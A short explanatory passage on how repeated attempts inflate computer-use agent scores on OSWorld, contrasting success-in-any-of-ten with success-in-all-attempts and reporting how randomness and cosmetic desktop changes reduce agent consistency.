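Repeated attempts can raise a score even more. Surfer 2 finished 60.1% of OSWorld tasks on the first try and 77.0% when a task counted as finished if any of ten attempts succeeded. A user benefits from the extra attempts only if somebody can tell which one worked and the failed ones did no damage, such as sending Dana the wrong budget. More attempts also make it more likely that a lax scorer will pass a wrong result.

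A stricter measure counts a task as solved only if every attempt succeeds. In tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Agent S3 with GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. On the remaining 42% or so, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

Random choices by the model explain only part of this inconsistency. Removing them made two smaller agents more reliable and a third less reliable, and all three still failed some tasks they completed on another attempt. Small changes to the screen can also make results less consistent. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop for two of three attempts, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished all three times fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.
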